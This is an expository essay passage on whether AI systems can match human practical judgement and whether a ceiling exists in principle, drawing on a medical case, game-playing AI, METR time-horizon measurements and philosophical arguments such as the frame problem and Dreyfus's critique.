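# Whether machines can reach human-level practical judgement, and whether there is a ceiling in principle

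## What practical judgement is and what would count as a ceiling

Practical judgement is the ability to decide well what to do in a particular case when rules, data and stated goals don't settle it. Doctors, judges, managers and parents all need it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), philosophy and economics disagree about whether machines can match people at it. Some think systems that learn from data are on course to do so. Others think something in computation, in learning or in the nature of judgement makes this impossible. Still others accept that judgement has hard limits but think these limits come from the world and apply to people as much as to computers.

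A case from general practice illustrates the skill. *Coping with complexity* (Treadwell, 2015) describes Mary, an invented but typical patient of a British family doctor. She is 82, lives alone and has an active social life. She has arthritis and a chronic lung disease, she broke a wrist five years ago, and tests have just found high blood pressure and kidney disease. The British guidance of the time had a recommendation for each condition, and following them all would put her on about ten drugs. Mary would rather take only what she needs. She dreads a disabling stroke but is philosophical about dying.

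Her doctor first has to see that this last fact matters. It appears in no guideline, and it changes which benefits count. In trials, treating blood pressure like hers cut the risk of a stroke from 5.2% to 3.3% over about four years, which is the kind of benefit she wants. The recommended kidney drug mainly guards against kidney failure, which Treadwell thinks is unlikely to be a goal of hers, and it brings a risk of falls. A single drug can also help with one goal and work against another. One of her inhalers lowers the risk of flare-ups and hospital admissions by 2.1 percentage points but raises the risk of pneumonia by 1.4 points. There is also little evidence on how well the kidney drug works for patients like her, since the trials enrolled people with diabetes or severe, progressive disease, and she has neither.

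Treadwell concedes that gathering this much evidence takes far too long for everyday practice, so judging well partly means knowing when to stop reading trials and which questions to ask Mary. She and the doctor might settle on three drugs, a painkiller, one blood-pressure tablet and an inhaler for when she is short of breath. That would be reasonable for Mary, but a patient with the same test results and a strong fear of heart attacks might reasonably keep the statin as well, because a trial in people over 70 found some reduction in heart attacks, though none in strokes.

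AI developers face a similar choice between rules and judgement. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, says that rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot, and are harder to talk a model out of. Judgement copes better with unforeseen situations, but outsiders find it harder to predict and evaluate. Anthropic mostly prefers judgement, keeps a few absolute prohibitions, and names "practical wisdom" among its aims. The document is a statement of intent, and the company warns that its models may not live up to it. The trade-off will still matter a good deal, because a simple rule that could grade every decision could usually have made those decisions too.

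"Practical wisdom" translates *phronesis*, which Aristotle distinguished from theoretical knowledge and craft in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Theoretical knowledge concerns what cannot be otherwise, such as the angles of a triangle, and a teacher can demonstrate it. Craft is skill in making things and aims at a product. Practical wisdom concerns how to act in varying circumstances with a view to living well as a whole. It requires knowledge of both general truths and particulars. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will cure nobody and will do worse than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Knowledge of particulars comes from experience, so Aristotle thought a young person could be a fine mathematician and still lack practical wisdom. He also thought practical wisdom required good character. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever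 goal one has chosen, and on his account it becomes practical wisdom only in someone whose goals are good. Practical judgement in the plain sense of deciding well leaves open whether good character is necessary.

### Prediction and judgement

Economists use the word more narrowly. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) describes a decision as choosing an action x while the state of the world, θ, is uncertain. Prediction supplies the probabilities by using a signal s to turn a prior distribution F(θ) into a sharper one, F(θ | s). The payoff u(x, θ) is what each action is worth in each state. A rational decision maker picks the x that maximises the expected payoff, ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s). Textbook theory takes u as given, but in Agrawal and colleagues' account somebody has to spend time and effort working out the payoffs, and they call that work judgement.

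Their example is a bank that must accept or decline a card payment. In a version with invented figures, the chance of fraud is 10%. Accepting the payment earns the bank 2 if it is honest and loses the bank 100 if it is fraudulent. Declining a fraudster costs nothing, but declining an honest customer costs 20 in annoyance and lost business.

| Action | Honest (90%) | Fraudulent (10%) | Expected payoff |
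|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +2 | −100 | −8.2 |
| Decline, if the insult costs 20 | −20 | 0 | −18 |
| Decline, if the insult costs 5 | −5 | 0 | −4.5 |

If the forecast chance of fraud is 10%, accepting is better than declining at an insult cost of 20, but declining is better at an insult cost of 5. The chance of fraud at which the bank should switch from accepting to declining is about 18% with the higher cost and about 6.5% with the lower one. Because 10% falls between these thresholds, a better fraud detector that still reported 10% would not help the bank choose between them.

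In their 2019 model, Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than show, that machines predict and people judge. Their reason is that AI at the time had no way, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed settings, to work out the values in people's heads. They grant in their conclusion that people can also encode judgement in a machine, and they speculate that wider use of AI might give firms occasion to study human judgement and program it.

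*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) had limited judgement to cases where nobody can state the objective in code. But a machine can sometimes learn what people cannot state. People cannot state how they recognise a face (an example from the 2019 paper), yet machines learned to do it from labelled photographs. A machine can likewise try to predict, from what a bank's managers have said and done before, what they would say about insulting a customer. Whether it can predict this well enough is an empirical question.

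The card example also starts after someone has decided that the options are accept and decline, though the bank could also phone the customer. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, now separate "payoff judgment", knowing which action to take in a given state, from "opportunity judgment", spotting where to start or improve something. Mary's doctor needs opportunity judgment to notice that the real question might be which drugs to stop, and payoff judgment to weigh the benefits and harms of each one correctly.

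### How machines learn to decide

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. To train one, engineers feed in an example, use a formula to measure how far the output is from the one they wanted, and calculate which small change to each number would reduce the error. They make those changes and repeat the process with an enormous number of further examples. A language model first learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) describes reinforcement learning, in which a system acts on an environment, receives a reward signal, and uses it to improve its policy, which is its way of picking actions in each state. Programmers do not write down how the system should decide in either kind of training.

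A distribution describes how likely each situation and each response is, in the data or in the world. A network that does well on the distribution it learned from may do badly on another. Doctors will recognise this problem, because Mary came from a different distribution from the patients in the kidney trials.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centres on a model directing its own process and use of tools. What the definitions share is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, with tools and little human direction. Such a system makes dozens of small decisions that no person looks at, and it must repeatedly decide whether to carry on or ask.

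### Three readings of "human-level"

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability), argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. People differ in schooling, culture and tools, and human competence is itself an adaptation to a rather narrow range of tasks. This seems right as an objection to a mathematical definition. It is a weaker objection to a comparison that specifies its terms, such as a comparison with competent family doctors who treat patients like Mary and have the same records. Even then, "as good as" can mean at least three things.

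Human-level judgement can mean that, on some stated set of cases, the machine's decisions turn out as well as those of competent people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sorts rival definitions of AGI, gives the best defence of requiring nothing more: if a system does expert-grade work across a wide range of paid jobs, asking for more looks like letting metaphysics obscure a plain fact. But performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and whoever makes the claim usually picks the set. A system could match doctors on a thousand written cases and still judge Mary's case badly, because no one wrote down her remark about dying.

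A more demanding reading requires the machine to handle the same variety of cases as a competent person, and to do so as reliably. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) applies this standard to intelligence in general, requiring both the versatility and the proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scored the models of its day on ten cognitive domains and found a "jagged" profile, strong on knowledge and very weak on long-term memory. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also use ten faculties, including social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They would rate a system on each faculty by the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They also warn of a kind of unreliability that an average score hides: the same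 system, given the same task several times, can produce wildly different results, especially when the task has many steps.

For practical judgement, competent people in the relevant role are a better comparison than the median adult. The median adult would handle Mary's prescription badly, so a system could match that standard on all ten faculties and still be far from a decent doctor.

On the remaining reading, practical judgement requires choosing the right act for the right reasons. Aristotle observed that people can do just acts without being just, if they act unwillingly, in ignorance or for some other motive, and that they can arrive at the right act by a false argument. Suppose a system recommends the right three drugs for Mary, but only because great age tends to go with short prescriptions in the text it learned from. It would then recommend the same drugs to another woman of 82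 who wants every extra month she can get, and for her they would be wrong. Testing the system on a wide enough range of cases would catch this mistake. Some philosophers also require that whoever judges have something at stake in the result, and no test of outcomes could show whether a machine does. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave such matters aside, since their framework measures what a system can do and not how it does it.

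An argument about one reading may not apply to another. For example, showing that machines can never judge for the right reasons would not show that their decisions will turn out worse. That conclusion needs a further premise, which can be tested.

### Kinds of ceiling, and whom they bind

A ceiling is a level of judgement that machines, or some stated class of machines, cannot pass however much data or computing power they get. The failure of this year's models at some task is not a ceiling, though it may be a symptom of one. People have proposed ceilings of quite different kinds:

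- Good judgement might not be computable, so that no program could give the right answer in every case, however long it ran.
- It might be computable but intractable. A program exists, and the time or memory it needs grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever use it.
- It might not be learnable. A workable program exists and would run quickly, but no training method can find it from the examples that are available.
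- The limit might come from uncertainty in the world, if the available information leaves the outcome open for any predictor at all.
- What judgement is might exclude machines, because judging takes a body, say, or a life of one's own.

*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) tested language models against the judgement of professional planners. The expert panel found that the models' answers mentioned the relevant considerations and cited suitable literature, but lacked "practical wisdom" or "professional sense". That finding concerns particular models, but the paper also claims that phronesis, or practical wisdom, consists in lived experience of institutions and communities, for which no amount of text can substitute. This ceiling follows from the paper's definition of phronesis, not from the panel's findings, and it applies at most to systems that learn from text. Berberich and Diepold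 start from the same Aristotelian emphasis on experience but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a machine cannot have practical wisdom *until* it has learned from realistic data, and that machine learning is learning from experience. The disagreement is over whether practical wisdom requires lived experience itself or only what one learns from it, which a machine might acquire in some other way.

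One of these limits, if real, would keep machines below human level only if it were one-sided, meaning that it applied to machines but not to people. A shared limit, which applies to both, would not stop machines from matching people. So an argument for a ceiling below human level must show both that the limit applies to machines and that it does not apply to people, and the second part is easy to forget. In the stroke example, treatment prevents about 19 strokes in four years among a thousand patients like those in the trials. Neither the doctor nor a computer with the same information can tell beforehand which 19, so this uncertainty gives the doctor no advantage. By contrast, if good judgement required a living body, that limit would be one-sided for every machine without one.

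Some gaps put machines at a disadvantage to people but are not ceilings for machines in general. The doctor watches Mary walk in from the waiting room and sees how unsteady she is. A text-only chatbot does not see this, and more text will not help it, but a camera might. Even a limit that applies only to machines could lie above anything that people manage in practice. It would then keep machines from judging perfectly, but not from judging as well as a good doctor.

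## The case from learned intuition and measured progress

An experienced doctor often knows what to do before she can say why. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks a machine can learn this kind of intuition. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he describes intuition as implicit knowledge that the brain has picked up from experience. He says it "is not magic" and expects that an AI system could eventually model it. His best-known evidence comes from the board game Go.

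### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, so no computer can work through every possible game. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. It used two neural networks to decide which continuations to examine.

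The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it on some 30 million positions from the games of strong human players to predict the moves they chose. The value network estimates the current player's chance of winning from a position. DeepMind trained it on positions from millions of games that an improved version of the policy network played against itself, along with the results of those games.

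During a game AlphaGo combined the two networks in a search. It built a tree of possible continuations by walking down from the current position many thousands of times. At each position s along the way, it took the move a with the highest value of (in simplified form)

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, Q is the average score of the positions it has led to, and c is a constant. Before the search has tried a move, N is zero, so a high P makes the search more likely to try it. After many tries the second term shrinks, and the choice depends mainly on Q. When a walk reached a position new to the tree, AlphaGo scored it with the value network and a quick play-out to the end of the game, then updated Q for every move on the path. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had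 tried most often.

Hardly any professional would have considered AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee. DeepMind later reported that the policy network had given a probability of about one in 10,000 that a human would choose it. AlphaGo won the game. Kohli (2026), who runs DeepMind's science programme, says in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that moves like this proved AI could "transcend human intuition". Move 37 does show that a program trained first on human examples can surpass the people who supplied them. But the policy network had learned to imitate people, and on its own it would almost never have picked this move. AlphaGo found it by searching and scoring the positions it reached. The move is therefore evidence for learned intuition combined with deliberation, and it doesn't show how much learned intuition can do alone.

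### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested this by removing the search. They took 530 million positions from 10 million chess games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program that looks far ahead, score every legal move in each position. Producing the 15 billion scores would have taken about 24 years without parallel processing, at roughly a twentieth of a second per move.

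They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict these scores. The largest had 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny for a current language model. To play, the network scores each legal move and the program picks the best one, without working out the opponent's replies. It still reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which the paper describes as grandmaster level, and it solved puzzles rated as high as 2867. It couldn't have done this by looking up stored answers, because most chess games soon reach a position nobody has played before.

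Later networks have done more. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) aimed for playing strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues had aimed to copy an engine. One of its examples is a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break through. Fortresses are hard for programs that search, because looking ahead mostly finds more moves that change nothing. The network found the only move that held the draw and scored the position as drawn. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied BT4, a network from the open-source Leela project that learned from games against itself. The paper describes BT4 as grandmaster-level on its policy network alone, but its own match is weak evidence for that, because BT4 won all five games against a single player rated a little over 2100, well below grandmaster level.

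Hassabis describes what happens in such systems as "precompute". Somebody does an enormous amount of slow calculation in advance, and training compresses the results into a network that can respond at once. Expert intuition looks the same from the outside. A grandmaster glances at the board and sees the move, and a doctor with thirty years' experience glances at Mary's prescription and sees that it is too long. Neither works through the alternatives one by one, but both did years of slower work first. If human intuition is the residue of past experience and deliberation, then a machine that can learn such a residue faces no special barrier.

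The resemblance is limited because both games had a score to learn from, either the final result or Stockfish's evaluation. Hassabis says his company looks for problems with a huge number of possible combinations, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective to maximise. Mary's case has many possible drug combinations and some data, but no agreed score. Her doctor has to work out what would count as a good result *for her*, and the chess experiments don't test that ability. They do confirm, as face recognition did, that a machine can learn a skill that nobody can put into rules.

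Hassabis doesn't claim that existing systems have reached human level. In the same interview he says they lack "true creativity", meaning the ability to come up with the question worth asking, which is close to what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgment. He also complains that they are inconsistent, since a model that solves olympiad mathematics can fail on an elementary problem if the wording changes slightly.

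### The argument from the brain

Hassabis calls the human brain "the only existence proof" that general intelligence is possible. The same argument can be made for judgement. People sometimes judge well, and they do so with their brains, which are physical systems, so physics doesn't forbid human-level judgement. Somebody who thinks that judgement depends on an immaterial soul will deny that a brain is enough. Anyone who accepts that it is enough has to give up the idea that all physical systems face a ceiling below human level.

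A digital computer is only one kind of physical system, so the argument extends to it only if it can reproduce whatever about brains matters for judgement. Hassabis believes that it can. He views the brain as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and suspects that ordinary computers can model most natural systems. His evidence is programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the folded shapes of proteins. An average protein could fold in roughly 10^300 ways, and AlphaFold finds a plausible shape within seconds. This is impressive, but it is rather indirect evidence that a computer can model a brain.

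Every brain known to judge well belongs to a person with a body, who grew up among other people and lived with the results of earlier decisions. A critic can agree that judgement is physical and still hold that it depends on the brain, body and history together, and that a network trained on text resembles only part of this system. The reply is that a machine could have a body and a history too. If so, the argument from the brain refutes the claim that all machines face a ceiling, but it is weak evidence about what existing machines can do.

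It also doesn't show how much this would cost or when it would happen. The sun proves that sustained nuclear fusion is possible, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station. Hassabis calls it an "open empirical question" whether scaling up present models will be enough for general intelligence, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more breakthroughs as large as the transformer. People who think human-level judgement is close rely on measurements of the pace of progress.

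### Time horizons

The measurement they cite most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's researchers had noticed that AI agents seemed to have the knowledge for single steps but struggled to string many together, so they looked at how long each task takes a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

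METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length t is the geometric mean of the times that the successful people took. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success, which one can write as

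p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. k measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h · 4^(−1/k), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1 and about a tenth if k is 0.6.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

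Horizons have grown quickly. METR (2026) reported in January that the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The horizon doubled every 196 days across models since 2019, every 131 days across those since 2023, and every 89 days across those since 2024. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

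By May 2026, the best model was almost too capable for METR's tests to measure. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, and it has very few that take people longer than a working day. When an agent solves nearly every task, a handful of failures determines where the success curve crosses 50%, and one flawed task can move the estimate by hours. The 80% horizon is easier to measure because it is shorter. Published estimates for the same model start at about three hours, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives the highest, four hours.

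The growth rate of METR's time horizons has held up better than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and correcting them could change the doubling time.

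Progress may also be speeding up because AI now helps to build AI. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 examining its internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that, since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its own benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She also said the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Anthropic had redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the estimate, and METR warned that an index of easily verified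 tasks may overstate the real improvement.

### Extending the curve to judgement

Anyone who infers human-level judgement from these figures assumes that the curve will keep rising on tasks like those METR measures, and that the gains will carry over to different kinds of tasks.

History supports the first assumption, but the shape of the curve depends on the units. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's model to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more generally that no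 measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. If he is right, a straight line on METR's chart describes task lengths but doesn't measure how much better the systems are getting.

The second assumption is the one that matters for practical judgement. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with full instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, partly to be fair, because the people it hires start with no background, like a new employee or a freelancer. But this removes much of the need for judgement, since nobody has to discover what the client really wants or notice that the instructions are wrong for this case. METR acknowledges that most jobs aren't like this. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

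A task's length is also a poor guide to how much judgement it needs. Mary's doctor may have ten minutes with her, and the decision is hard because the doctor has to know which of the things Mary says should change the plan. A person who lacks that skill wouldn't acquire it by spending 16 hours with her.

There is also reason to expect faster progress on checkable tasks than on others. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, works best when a computer can tell at once whether an answer is right. Such tasks are also easy to put in a benchmark. So METR's original tasks are a sample of the work that current training improves most, and the trend on them could be steeper than the trend elsewhere.

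METR has begun to test this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account from MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

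Those who expect the trend to carry over have a good answer to much of this. They can grant that systems perform worse on messy work and argue that their performance is rising there as well. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, with different starting points. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents have also improved at real research work. Their estimated success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. The comparison is rough, because researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved, but the tasks were real ones that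 nobody had tidied up for a benchmark.

On this view, messiness delays progress, perhaps not by much. Naam calculates that at 80% success, the horizon predicted from benchmarks is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Either gap is a little over five doublings. At four months per doubling, the real horizon would reach today's benchmark level in less than two years.

Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures because he finds the gap is growing. He puts the 80% horizon for real research work at about 9 minutes at Google and, after a generous adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend implied, and if that continues, the gap will never close.

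The two readings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, so Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes is about a tenth of it. For Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, the 80% horizon was about a quarter or a fifth of the 50% one. In the formula, k is smaller for real work, which means that length predicts success less well. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work supports this, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An agent's 80% horizon can barely move even as it gets much better at long tasks, because it keeps failing at a minority of short ones.

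Which horizon matters depends on who bears the consequences of a failure. A researcher can run an agent four times and throw away the bad results, provided she can recognise them. Mary takes one set of drugs, and it may be years before anyone knows whether they were the right ones. For decisions like hers, even an 80% success rate would be a low standard, and METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately. Extrapolation also needs some progress to start from, and there is none yet on METR's evaluation-design task, where no model has produced anything the staff found useful.

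## The case that computers cannot tell what matters in an open situation

Mary's doctor has to work out what matters during the consultation, without the success criteria that come with METR's tasks. Several philosophers and biologists think a computer could never do this, and most of them argue along similar lines. Judging well in an open situation, they argue, means picking out the few facts that bear on the decision from an unlimited number that might. On this view, a computer can only work on a problem once somebody has fixed the possible facts and options. Real situations don't come with these already fixed, and no set of instructions for fixing them covers every case, so a computer will eventually miss something that a sensible person would have noticed.

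### The frame problem

The oldest version of this case came out of attempts to give machines common sense through logic. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, described the world as a set of facts that can change from one situation to the next, with rules for what each action changes. They also needed rules for what each action leaves unchanged. Without such a rule, a program can't infer that a man still has a telephone after he looks up a number in the phone book. With n actions and m changeable facts, a programmer might need m × n of these rules. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts would need up to 100,000, nearly all of them obvious. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

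Logicians have largely solved it in that form. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, replaced the rules for each pair of fact and action with a single rule for each fact F:

F holds after action a if and only if a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make it false.

The rule for "he has a telephone" lists actions that would make the statement false, such as losing or selling the phone, and every other action leaves it unchanged by default. But the programmer still has to think of everything that could make the statement false.

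The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984) illustrated the wider difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out. It knows the bomb is on the wagon, but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its plans, but the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and the bomb goes off again while it sits outside the room listing the thousands of consequences it has decided to ignore.

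The last robot fails because it has to examine every fact, including the irrelevant ones, to decide whether it is relevant. A list of relevant topics wouldn't help much, because almost anything can matter in some case. For example, a bus timetable can matter in treating high blood pressure if the doctor is considering a drug that makes people urinate more and the patient takes an hour-long bus ride to see her friends.

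Language models handle this quite differently. Vaswani, Shazeer, Parmar and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. For each word i of a text (strictly, each piece of a word), the network computes two lists of numbers, a query q_i and a key k_i, using parameters it has learned in training. The weight that word i gives to word j is then

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d),

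where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the words that word i can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the larger its share of the weight, and the network passes on a mixture of information from those words in these proportions. It does this many times over, in many layers. So the network does consult everything in the text, but it needs only some multiplications for each pair of words, where Dennett's robot needed a proof for every consequence. Nobody wrote down what is relevant to what.

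This is a good answer to the charge that sifting for relevance must take forever, at least for facts in the text, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights are right. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Shahrokhi and colleagues, 2024) added an irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Across the models tested, such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%. This was a fault in the models of 2024, not a ceiling on what machines can do. Attention also can't weigh a fact that nobody has typed in. If Mary hasn't mentioned her friends, the system has to come up with the question itself.

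### Skill and conduct without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, thought the frame problem came from a mistaken theory of skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he denied that people act by applying rules to neutral facts. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how adults acquire a skill, such as driving, in five stages.

| Stage | How the learner decides | At the wheel |
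|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that anyone can recognise | Changes gear at a set speed |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses cues that only experience teaches | Listens to the engine |
| Competent | Chooses a goal, which settles what to attend to, and feels responsible for the choice | Decides to hurry, and watches for gaps in the traffic |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Feels that the car is too fast for a wet bend, then decides whether to brake |
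| Expert | Sees what matters and what to do together | Eases off without deciding to |

If Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus are right, only novices face the frame problem. Experts don't have to search for the relevant facts, because they already see the situation as one that calls for a certain response. In an experiment the brothers describe, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud about once a second. The sums left him hardly any attention for analysis, but he still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

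All this was aimed at expert systems, the leading commercial AI of the 1980s. Engineers built them by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. The Dreyfuses expected such systems to be competent at best, because an expert who has to state his rules can only fall back on the ones he learned as a beginner. They were broadly right, and many companies had lost interest by the early 1990s. There were exceptions, such as a rule-based program called MYCIN. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu et al., 1979) describes a blinded trial in which specialists found MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time in ten meningitis cases, compared with 62.5% for the best of five Stanford faculty members. But a person had already reduced each case to the facts that MYCIN's rules could use.

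Learned networks store no such rules, and the search-free chess programs look much like the Dreyfuses' expert. The brothers anticipated this reply in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They welcomed neural networks as an escape from the theory of rules, but pointed out that any set of examples can be generalised in endless ways. A network will generalise as people do only if it treats the same things as similar, and they thought this would require human needs, emotions and something like a human body. Hubert Dreyfus liked to tell of an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees. It had actually learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks and those without were taken on different days. The story may well be apocryphal, but networks do commonly learn accidental patterns of this kind.

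In current terms, the Dreyfuses were worried about inductive bias, which is what a learning method assumes in advance about which patterns are likely. This worry applies to every network, so it remains relevant to systems without hand-written rules, but it is a much weaker claim than the case against those rules. Text written by people reflects much of what they find similar and important, and a model trained on it learns some of this indirectly. How much it learns is an empirical question, and on the kiwi problem, models in 2024 had not learned enough.

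John McDowell (1979) made a parallel claim about ethics in *Virtue and Reason*. He argued that however carefully someone drafts a code of kindness, applying it mechanically will sometimes be plainly wrong. He used Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding two and who, after 1,000, writes 1,004 and 1,008, sincerely believing that this is the same thing as before. The earlier examples don't rule that out, and any further rule for interpreting them could be misread in the same way. Most people continue alike because they share interests, reactions and a sense of what counts as the same. McDowell concluded that a good person has learned to see which of the facts in front of her matters, rather than deducing what to do from principles.

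McDowell drew no conclusion about computers, and to get one a critic has to add the premise that a computer can do only what some code prescribes. That premise is true in the sense that each step a network takes is arithmetic that could be written down. But these are rules for multiplying numbers, and McDowell was denying that there are adequate rules stated in terms of kindness, need or harm. A physiologist might one day write equations for every neuron in the doctor's head without producing a manual of good doctoring. So a machine can compute conduct that is uncodifiable in McDowell's sense. Wittgenstein's pupil is a person, and children also have to learn from a limited number of examples, so people face the gap between examples and future cases too. A critic would have to show that training cannot give a machine the common human life that gets most children across that gap.

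### Arguments aimed at learning systems too

Some biologists think that learning doesn't solve this problem for computers. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) base their argument on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to somebody with a goal. An engine block holds an engine's cylinders, but it can also serve as a paperweight or crack a coconut with its corners. Nobody can list all of its uses in advance, because they depend on goals and circumstances that haven't arisen yet, and one use can't be deduced from another. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm needs a predefined space of possibilities, so it can't find truly new uses, as organisms do all the time. They conclude that AI in its present, algorithmic form cannot achieve general intelligence.

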